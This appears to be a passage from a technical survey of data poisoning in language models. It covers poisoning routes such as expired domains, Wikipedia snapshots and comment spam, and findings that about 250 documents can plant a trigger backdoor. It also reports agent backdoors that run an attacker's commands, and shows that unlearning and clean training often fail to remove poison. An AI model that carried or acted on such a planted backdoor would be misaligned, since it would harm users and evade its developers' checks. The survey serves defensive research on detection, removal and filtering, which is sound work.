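Some image datasets, including LAION's, are lists of links. Whoever controls a linked site at the time of download decides what the downloader receives, and anyone can buy an expired domain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M would have cost $60. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on official copies of the site, which are made on a predictable schedule. If an attacker edits a page just before it is copied, the bad edit stays in the copy. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

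Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited lapsed domains. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then served different pictures, and the only match belonged to a speculator who returned advertisements. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets they had studied adopted integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original. These checks also reject harmless changes. Within about five months, 175 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly, and none of the changed images the researchers inspected looked malicious.

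Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern text corpus. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind OLMo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied user comments, which appear on sites of every kind. In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments that the researchers inserted, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the corpus:

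$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues think is feasible with automated posting. They inserted the comments into stored copies of pages rather than live sites, so the estimate does not account for spam protection. It is also based on one developer's filters, and others may be stricter. They also used this method to rule out advertisements as a route, because the text of advertisements does not appear in the crawler's copies.

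### Planted pages and changed models

In early 2025 the monitoring organisation NewsGuard reported that a Russian network of sites called Pravda was flooding the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models would use them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Such a report is evidence that someone planted text, and perhaps of their motive. It doesn't show that a model learned anything from it, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can repeat a page that wasn't in their training data.

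Studies from 2026 mostly suggest that material from hostile states reaches AI answers through search. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian answers. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

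The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked two models about topics that mainstream news had barely covered. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Since GDI chose topics on which a search would find little else, the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's summary, about one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, while 52% directly rebutted them.

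The remedy depends on whether an answer came from search or from pretraining. An operator can exclude a site from search today, as GDI suggests, but a model already trained on the site keeps what it learned. To attribute an answer to pretraining, researchers would have to switch off search and show that a model trained without the planted pages answers differently. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so the evidence about training comes from experiments on smaller models.

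### A fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments usually let the attacker poison a percentage of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the corpus grows.

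The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

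The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

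The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. If the attacker instead needed a fixed 0.1% of the corpus, the number of documents for the largest model would be

$$\frac{0.001 \times 260\text{ billion}}{1{,}680} \approx 155{,}000.$$

| Training data | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
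| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

The last row is an extrapolation, and Souly and colleagues tested nothing near that size. If the pattern continues, a larger corpus gives attackers more places to publish without requiring them to publish more poisoned documents.

The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The trigger also hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text probably does little to undo what the model has learned about it. In a second experiment, the researchers continued pretraining Pythia 6.9B with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, which supports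 the finding of a fixed count.

The percentage of corrupted training data still matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share $r$ of its training data is corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly $C r^a$, where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. So an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general needs more corrupted text for a larger corpus.

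Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of a 4-billion-parameter agent (a model that acts by using software tools) to train it to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

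Souly and colleagues backdoored models during pretraining to produce gibberish or German, and they placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, where no filter could remove them. This does not show that 250 web documents can make a frontier model do something harmful. They also got Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which someone who can only publish web pages usually cannot reach. They left open whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

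### Which effects survive post-training

That later training, called post-training, usually begins with examples of good answers and continues with preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then trained on clean data in both steps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, turned poisoned models of up to 4 billion parameters into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Their post-training also included reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks.

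| Effect of the poison | Study | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
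| Favouring a product or a false claim, with no trigger | Zhang and colleagues | A consistent bias |
| Favouring a company or product, with no trigger | Graf and colleagues | At 1.3 billion parameters, 2.6 percentage points, down from 19.0 |
| Switching to German after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | Almost none |
| Running an attacker's command after a trigger | Hu and colleagues | At 4 billion parameters, 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger |

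Except for the German result, every row comes from models with 0.1% of their pretraining data poisoned. Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of the gibberish poison, and it still worked at 0.001%. That is about a million tokens, not far from the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments. Since all their models trained on the same amount of text, their results alone can't show whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the data.

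The trigger's failure to unlock harmful answers is encouraging but not conclusive. It still changed those models' behaviour, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to learn the intended response, so a more capable model might learn it.

The two studies of bias had conflicting results. Graf and colleagues tested biased claims taken from the earlier study, such as that one car brand is better than another, but found that post-training removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. They used different post-training data and tested only three pairs of names, while the earlier study tested 100. A developer can't assume either outcome from this evidence.

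The test of the German backdoor was unusually favourable to the defender. Souly and colleagues trained the model on German questions with English answers, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. They did this to imitate safety training, which teaches a model not to do what an attacker wants. But a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted cannot choose examples that oppose it.

The agent results are the most worrying because the planted command would let an attacker run any program on the user's machine. The 10.5% is for a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and the 92.7% is for ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a rate $p$ of about 8% per attempt:

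$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.08.$$

The 8% figure is a minimum, because the average must be higher when prompts differ. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% of prompts at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Whether the trend continues in much larger models is unknown.

With only 2,500 poisoned documents in the pretraining data, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the other experiment, so a harmful action seems to need more poison than a simple malfunction. The comparison is rough, because one experiment measured success after post-training and the other before it. Hu and colleagues also ran this test only once, with the weaker of their two triggers.

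### Differential privacy and groups of records

DP limits how much one record can change the trained model, so it also limits what one poisoned record can do. For several records, the limit weakens quickly. Let $D_0$ be a clean corpus, $D_k$ the same corpus with $k$ poisoned records added, and $B$ the set of models that contain the backdoor. If someone adds the records one at a time, each addition can multiply the probability of ending up in $B$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With δ = 0 for simplicity, $k$ additions give

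$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in B]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0)\in B].$$

This is group privacy, which means $k$ records together have a privacy budget of $k\varepsilon$. Suppose training on clean data would produce the backdoor by accident once in a million runs. At ε = 2, the guarantee allows the following:

| Poisoned records | Largest factor, $e^{2k}$ | Highest probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
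| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 163,000 | 16% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No limit |
| 250 | about $10^{217}$ | No limit |

For 250 records, the combined budget is 500. Limiting the factor to 10 would require ε ≈ 0.009 per record, far stricter than the budgets at which DP training of language models already loses accuracy. A nonzero δ also grows with group size. If the privacy unit is a text sequence shorter than a typical poisoned document, each document counts as several records, which weakens the bound further.

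The attack may fail even when the bound is useless, because clipping still limits each document's influence on the model and the added noise may hide a small group's combined effect. But this would have to be tested, and a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try.

The privacy unit can also help the defender. If a company fine-tunes on customers' messages with DP and treats each customer as the privacy unit, 250 poisoned messages from one customer count as a single record. At ε = 2, those messages can raise the probability of a backdoor by at most a factor of 7.4, unless the attacker opens many accounts. This approach is much harder for a web corpus, because developers often can't tell which pages come from the same person.

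DP that begins at fine-tuning does not bound the effect of even a single poisoned document in the pretraining data. Its guarantee assumes fixed starting weights, and a poisoned web page changes those weights.

### Filters, clean training and detection

Developers already remove duplicate documents and low-quality text. Deduplication removes the extra copies when an attacker publishes the same page many times, but the poisoned documents in these experiments differed from one another. When Graf and colleagues added whole-document deduplication, just as many of their poisoned pages survived.

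The other filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with natural comments. They were mostly removing low-quality pages, and there is little sign that they detected the poison. An attacker can compensate by posting poisoned comments on more pages.

Zhang and colleagues expect that filters could detect gibberish but would probably miss biased product comparisons, which look like normal English. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the biased claims. The 250-document result is for gibberish, which developers therefore have a good chance of removing. The survival rate for comments was measured on short questions and answers, so it can't be combined with the 250-document figure to conclude that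 190,000 attempts would plant a backdoor.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. In the Pythia experiments, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps of clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. But clean post-training left most of Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor in place. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether a backdoor is gone.

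Ordinary capability tests do little to detect poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *Gaperon* (2025) released French and English models pretrained with harmless triggers for researchers to practise on. Zhang and colleagues propose that large developers plant similar triggers in their own training runs and see which survive. A method that finds these triggers may still miss other kinds of backdoor, and any backdoor it finds must still be removed from the trained model.

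For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before it runs, restricting what the agent may access, and asking a person to approve risky commands. A company can apply these measures without knowing the trigger or having seen the model's pretraining data. They offer much less protection against a chatbot that slightly favours one product, because each of its answers can look normal.

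## Unlearning when the pretraining data is taken as given

The strongest unlearning guarantees usually cover only the last stage of a model's training. If a customer's details were also in the pretraining data, a company can provably unlearn her messages and still have a model that reproduces her address. The usual unlearning tests for language models would not reveal this, because they compare against a "clean" model that starts from the same pretrained weights. Poisoned data is even harder to unlearn, and retraining without the poisoned examples a developer has found can bring the backdoor back.

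### Certified removal

Let $D$ be a training set, $x$ the record that someone wants deleted, and $A$ a training procedure with some randomness. A removal method $M$ takes the trained model $A(D)$ and updates it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, say that $M$ achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set $T$ of possible models,

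$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[M(A(D),D,x)\in T]}{\Pr[A(D\setminus x)\in T]}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The denominator describes retraining without the record. When ε is small, nobody who sees the updated model can tell whether the developer removed the record or never had it. As with differential privacy (DP), a looser version adds a small δ.

A DP model satisfies the definition of certified removal without any update, but the reverse doesn't hold. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and copies the label of the closest one, isn't private at all, but deleting a stored example removes its influence completely. Certified removal therefore allows more accurate models than DP, if the developer is willing to do some work for each removal request.

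Updated weights can reveal that a removed example was in the training data even when they are close to the retrained weights. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each training example controls its own weight. Retraining without an example would leave its weight at exactly zero, so if a removal method shrinks the weight to 0.001, the nonzero value still shows that the example was there.

### Deleting a record with one Newton step

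Their method works on linear models such as logistic regression. Training finds the weights $w^*$ at which the gradients of all the examples, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, add up to zero. Deleting the example $(x_n, y_n)$ upsets this balance by

$$\Delta=\lambda w^*+\nabla\ell(w^{*\top}x_n,y_n),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. A single Newton step restores the balance approximately:

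$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, the loss on an example $y$ is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, and there is no penalty. For the examples 2, 4 and 9, the best weight is their mean, 5. Deleting the 9 gives $\Delta=5-9=-4$. The two remaining examples each contribute 1 to $H$, so $H=2$ and the step moves the weight to $5-4/2=3$, the mean of 2 and 4.

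The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In logistic regression, the second derivatives change as the weights move, so a small gradient remains after the step. For inputs of length at most 1, the gradient's size is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

The direction of even a small leftover gradient could reveal the deleted record. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, so that an outsider cannot tell a leftover gradient from a slightly different random draw. Each removal leaves a little more gradient behind, and once the total is too large for the random term to mask, the developer has to retrain. A larger random term allows more removals but lowers accuracy.

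The proof requires a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have.

### An extractor that "does not require removal"

To use the method with deep networks, Guo and colleagues applied it only to a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network. This network, the feature extractor, turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers that the classifier learns from. They assume the extractor's training data is public, by which they mean it "does not require removal".

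For LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the extractor had been trained on a billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet. Supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and a removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain the classifier. For film reviews, the extractor was RoBERTa, and a removal took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining.

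These savings do apply to the people in LSUN. But the paper opens with people who ask a photo-sharing platform to delete their pictures, and Instagram's users could make the same request. The method could not fulfill it, because it never changes the extractor.

### A deletion request from someone in both datasets

Suppose the company fine-tunes only a final linear layer on its customers' messages, $S$. Someone else trained the extractor, $G(P)$, on web text $P$. A customer whose address is on a page in $P$ asks the company to delete her data.

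The company computes the features of her messages and takes the Newton step. If $A$ now stands for training the final layer, certified removal guarantees that the result is nearly indistinguishable from

$$A(S\setminus x,\;G(P)).$$

She probably wanted something closer to $A(S\setminus x,\,G(P\setminus x))$, where $x$ is everything about her in either dataset. Instead, the extractor still contains whatever it learned from her page. The attack by Abascal and colleagues detected pretraining images through a fine-tuned model, and it worked best when the pretrained layers stayed frozen, as they do here.

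Her page has also affected the final layer in a way that the certificate doesn't cover. The extractor computed the features of every customer's messages, and without her page those features would have been slightly different. A related problem occurs in graphs, where a model mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours and deleting one node changes the others. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022), in *Certified Graph Unlearning*, handle it by adding a term to $\Delta$:

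$$\sum_{i\neq n}\left[\nabla\ell(w^{*\top}z_i,y_i)-\nabla\ell(w^{*\top}z_i',y_i)\right].$$

In this sum, $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the features of a remaining example before and after the deletion. When the deletion does not change these features, the sum is zero and the method reduces to the original one.

Chien and colleagues can compute $z_i'$ with little computation because the mixing follows a fixed formula. With a pretrained extractor, the company would need to know what features the network would have produced if it had been trained without the customer's page. The direct way to find out is to pretrain the network again, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

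### Making the extractor private

Guo and colleagues also prove that if an extractor trained on private data is DP with budget $\varepsilon_{DP}$, and removal from the final layer has budget $\varepsilon_{CR}$, the whole procedure achieves certified removal with budget $\varepsilon_{DP}+\varepsilon_{CR}$, just as the budgets of two DP stages add up. This covers the customer whose data is in both datasets. The developer doesn't need to update the extractor, because DP already limits how much any record can affect it.

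They tested this on photographs of house numbers. At a total ε of about 0.1, a private extractor with a removable final layer reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely with DP reached 22.7%. Removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took more than an hour and a half. The final layer needs much less noise than DP would add, and it can partly correct for the extractor's noisy features.

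This experiment supported only ten removals, and because of group privacy, the researchers gave the extractor a tenth of its intended budget per record. This limit becomes serious at web scale. If 10,000 people wanted a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained without any of their records, even a budget of 0.01 per record would add up to 100, though each person would still have the 0.01 guarantee for her own record alone. The extractor in the test was also a small network, and DP reduces accuracy far more when pretraining large models.

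### The reference model in language-model tests

Most unlearning methods for language models come without proofs, so researchers compare the result with a model that never trained on the forget set. If that model starts from pretrained weights, "never" covers only the training after pretraining.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of a person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and whose details a web-trained model can repeat. To control exactly what a model learns about a person, the researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on this data. An unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of these invented authors from a model. The researchers compare the result with the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

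For each question, the benchmark divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, which counts as good forgetting.

The reference model works for invented people because a model could only have learned about them from fine-tuning. For a real customer, the reference would be $F(S\setminus x, w)$, and the base weights $w$ may already contain her address. An unlearning method could produce a model that matches this reference perfectly, and both models could still repeat the address.

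The same shortcut appears even where researchers describe the reference as retraining from scratch. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces exact unlearning as retraining from scratch, but the reference in its experiments is the same pretrained model fine-tuned again without the forget set. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) and *TULIP* (2026) also score their methods on TOFU against a model trained only on the remaining authors. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers use such a model as an approximation because they usually can't obtain the full pretraining corpus.

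Wu and colleagues also show that exact unlearning can help an attacker who kept a copy of the old model. Their attacker has the first half of a deleted record and compares how the old and new models continue it. Since the two models differ mainly in whether they trained on the forget set, exaggerating the difference between their predictions steers the text towards the deleted data. On the TOFU benchmark, a small model called Phi-1.5 produced the exact second half for 7.0% of records before unlearning and 0.5% afterwards. Using both models together raised the rate to 12.0%. Taking the old model offline doesn't prevent this attack if people have already downloaded its weights.

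### Requests that don't match what the model learned

A person who asks for deletion usually can't see what the model has memorised about her, so she may leave out some of it or list facts the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this forget-set misalignment and tests both mistakes on 20 of TOFU's invented authors.

For each author, the researchers used three groups of five questions. The model had learned the answers to the first two groups but not the third. An incomplete request covered only the first group, while an over-broad request covered the first and third. They then used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. The table shows the average probability the model gave to correct answers.

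| Facts | Before unlearning | 60 steps, incomplete request | 60 steps, over-broad request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned about the same authors, but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Learned about other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| About real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

After the incomplete request, the omitted facts fell only to 0.624, close to the 0.658 of unrelated facts that the model was supposed to keep. The omitted facts therefore became less likely mainly because gradient ascent damaged the model in general, and removing other facts about the same person had little additional effect on them.

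The over-broad request did more damage than the incomplete one. A fact the model never learned has no particular trace in the weights to reverse, so the updates mostly disturb weights that other facts depend on. The damage was smaller in the wording of the answers, where overlap with correct answers about real authors was 0.750 after the over-broad request and 0.776 after the incomplete one. Gradient ascent is also a crude method, and the retained facts lost about a third of their probability even when the request contained nothing false.

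Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a method that builds the forget set from the model itself. It prompts the model for facts about a person, follows up on the details, and drops answers that the model doesn't repeat consistently. With gradient ascent on TOFU, CONFS lowered the score on target answers to 0.372 and left the score on retained answers at 0.621. Using the benchmark's own forget data gave 0.303 and 0.331, so CONFS removed slightly less and preserved much more. But the model had never learned 54% of the items in the CONFS forget set, compared with 91% for a simpler method that prompts a language model to recall facts freely.

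CONFS doesn't need the original data, so it suits a company without the pretraining corpus. But it can find only what the model reveals in response to its questions. It also uses GPT-4o to sort the model's statements into separate facts, which would be awkward when the statements contain real people's secrets.

### Facts from pretraining are harder to remove

An unlearned model may give wrong answers because the information is gone, or because it has learned not to use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to distinguish the two. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, like the years of unrelated events, learning some does not help the model guess the others. If it can answer the held-out questions after retraining,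 the information must still have been in the weights.

Each test retrained the model, usually Llama 3 8B, on 628 facts and held out another 157. Three of the datasets covered material the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous subjects. The fourth consisted of invented names and birth years, which the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other data, training on incorrect answers, and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on the target text.

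Every method failed on the pretraining facts. After retraining on the other facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that never underwent unlearning. This ratio counts lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so the share of information that survived was probably somewhat lower. The information often came back even after unlearning strong enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

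For the invented birthdays, the ratio fell below 35% with two of the three methods but remained high with RMU. A model that had never trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy, so a ratio below 35% is roughly what guessing would give. These two methods seem to have removed nearly all the information about the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger initially missed this difference because their first birthday dataset gave some names two birthdays. Recovery seemed to work on that version. After a reviewer noticed the mistake and they fixed it, they could no longer recover the birthdays, while the results for pretraining facts stayed the same.

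The test can detect hidden birthdays. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, which left the information in place. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. That is plausible, but the birthdays differ from the other facts in two ways: the model learned them later, and they are random inventions unconnected to anything else it learned. One dataset can't show which difference matters. Researchers could find out by putting the same invented birthdays into a pretraining corpus and repeating the test.

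Until someone does, a good score on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove real people's details from a base model. It may still be decent evidence that the method can remove the company's own fine-tuning data, which seems easier to remove. But TOFU measures the model's answers, and Hong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that such behavioural tests can miss information that remains in the weights.

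### Unlearning known poison

Poison should be easier to unlearn in one respect, because removing it ought to improve the model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each the exact set of poisoned examples and 10% of the computation used in the original training.

They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge IMDb film reviews, usually with 1.5% of the data poisoned. No method removed every kind of poison. Continued training on clean data, the simplest method, largely repaired general damage. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, the image network's accuracy was 69.6%. Continued training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining without the poisoned pictures. However, continued training mostly failed against attacks that target particular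 inputs.

One of their attacks can be used to test whether unlearning worked. The researchers add faint, secret random noise to some training pictures, which hardly affects accuracy. After unlearning, they check whether the model's gradients on the original pictures still correlate with that noise. Most of the methods appeared to have worked under an ordinary membership inference test, but the noise test showed that traces remained. An auditor who ran only the ordinary test would have approved models that had not forgotten the data.

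Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. The first is that poison moves the weights farther than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the methods could take. The second is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. This fits the agent backdoors described earlier, most of which survived clean post-training.

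The poison entered GPT-2 during fine-tuning, and facts learned then seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. The experiment doesn't show how well the methods would remove poison learned from a web corpus, but it gives little reason to expect them to succeed.

### Why retraining can bring the poison back

In a deletion request, someone names the data that has to go. A developer who discovers poison has usually found only part of it. Let $S_m$ be all the manipulated examples and $S_f$ those that the developer has identified. Retraining then gives

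$$A(D\setminus S_f),$$

which still trains on everything in $S_m$ that nobody found. For privacy, this is the gold standard, and unlearning methods try to approximate it cheaply. For poison, a perfect approximation may contain the same backdoor.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how much of the manipulated data a developer has to find. They put a small patch of white pixels in 1% of the training pictures (500 on CIFAR-10) and labelled them all as the same wrong class. Retraining without the pictures the developer had identified brought no improvement until that was at least 80% of them, because the unidentified ones were enough to teach the model to respond to the patch again. Most other methods also train on the remaining data and failed in the same way.

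The threshold depends on the attack. When the researchers instead swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the wrong labels. It takes many examples to confuse two classes but only a few to create a backdoor.

The consequences could be worse for a language model. In the experiments described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor and 100 were not, whatever the size of the corpus. If an attacker had inserted 500, a developer would have to find 400 of them to get down to 100.

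Deletion can even trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds both poison and camouflage examples that cancel its effect, so the trained model seems normal. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage, and the poison takes effect once the developer retrains without it. The attack relies on faithful retraining, so better unlearning would not prevent it.

### Dampening the affected weights

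One method did well against the white-pixel trigger. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed for ordinary deletion requests, edits the weights directly:

1. Estimate how much each weight matters for the forget set, and how much it matters for the training data as a whole.
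2. Select the weights that matter far more for the forget set.
3. Shrink each of them, with the largest reductions where the imbalance is greatest.

SSD doesn't train on the remaining data, so undiscovered poison can't reintroduce the trigger. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed the backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned pictures. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and it didn't correct the confusion caused by swapped cat and dog labels. The trigger's effect was concentrated in a few weights, some of which mattered 800 times as much for the poison as for other data. The label confusion was spread more evenly, so there was no small group of weights to shrink.

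Foster's group has since reduced the damage. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, use an estimate of importance that is less likely to select a useful weight by mistake. They also choose how strongly to intervene by watching how the model's accuracy on the known poison changes. Averaged over different amounts of poison, with between one example and all of it identified, the results were:

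| Method | Triggered pictures classified correctly again | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | – |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

This is substantial progress on a narrow problem, since the tests used image classifiers and mostly simple triggers. SSD was also among the methods that failed to remove every poison in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, even with the complete list of poisoned examples. Success against visible triggers may therefore not carry over to subtler attacks.

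These methods also need a representative sample of the poison and an estimate of how important each weight is for the rest of the training data. The original developer might have both, but a company that downloaded the base model normally has neither, and would have to estimate the weights' importance from other text. The company can't solve the problem by retraining either, because fine-tuning again without suspicious messages starts from the same base model, which already contains any backdoor from the web text.

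## Hazardous knowledge and the filtering of training data

Unlearning methods struggle to remove what a model learned in pretraining, so some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the corpus. They mainly filter out hazardous knowledge, which is information that could help someone cause serious harm, such as dual-use biology. Filtering measurably reduces what a model knows about a subject, and in most tests this is harder to undo than safeguards added later. But filtering assumes that everything left in the corpus is harmless, and anyone with the model's weights and the right data can restore much of the missing knowledge.

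### What each filter can promise

The company in the earlier example can screen its customers' messages for dangerous content before fine-tuning. If the screening works, the company can truthfully say only that fine-tuning taught the model nothing dangerous, because the base model may already have learned from the web how to make a weapon.

The company can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or check its answers before customers see them. These safeguards can work while the company runs the model on its own computers, but they offer much less protection if people can download the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can easily disable an external filter, and that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model.

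Filtering the pretraining data changes what the base model learns. It can support the claim that a model knows less about a subject than the same model trained on the unfiltered corpus, at least on the tests used. The much stronger claim that the model has no hazardous knowledge holds only if the filter missed nothing important and the model can't work out the missing facts from what remains. Pretraining filters therefore still rely on the public-data assumption, but only for the documents that pass.

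### Two stages of filtering

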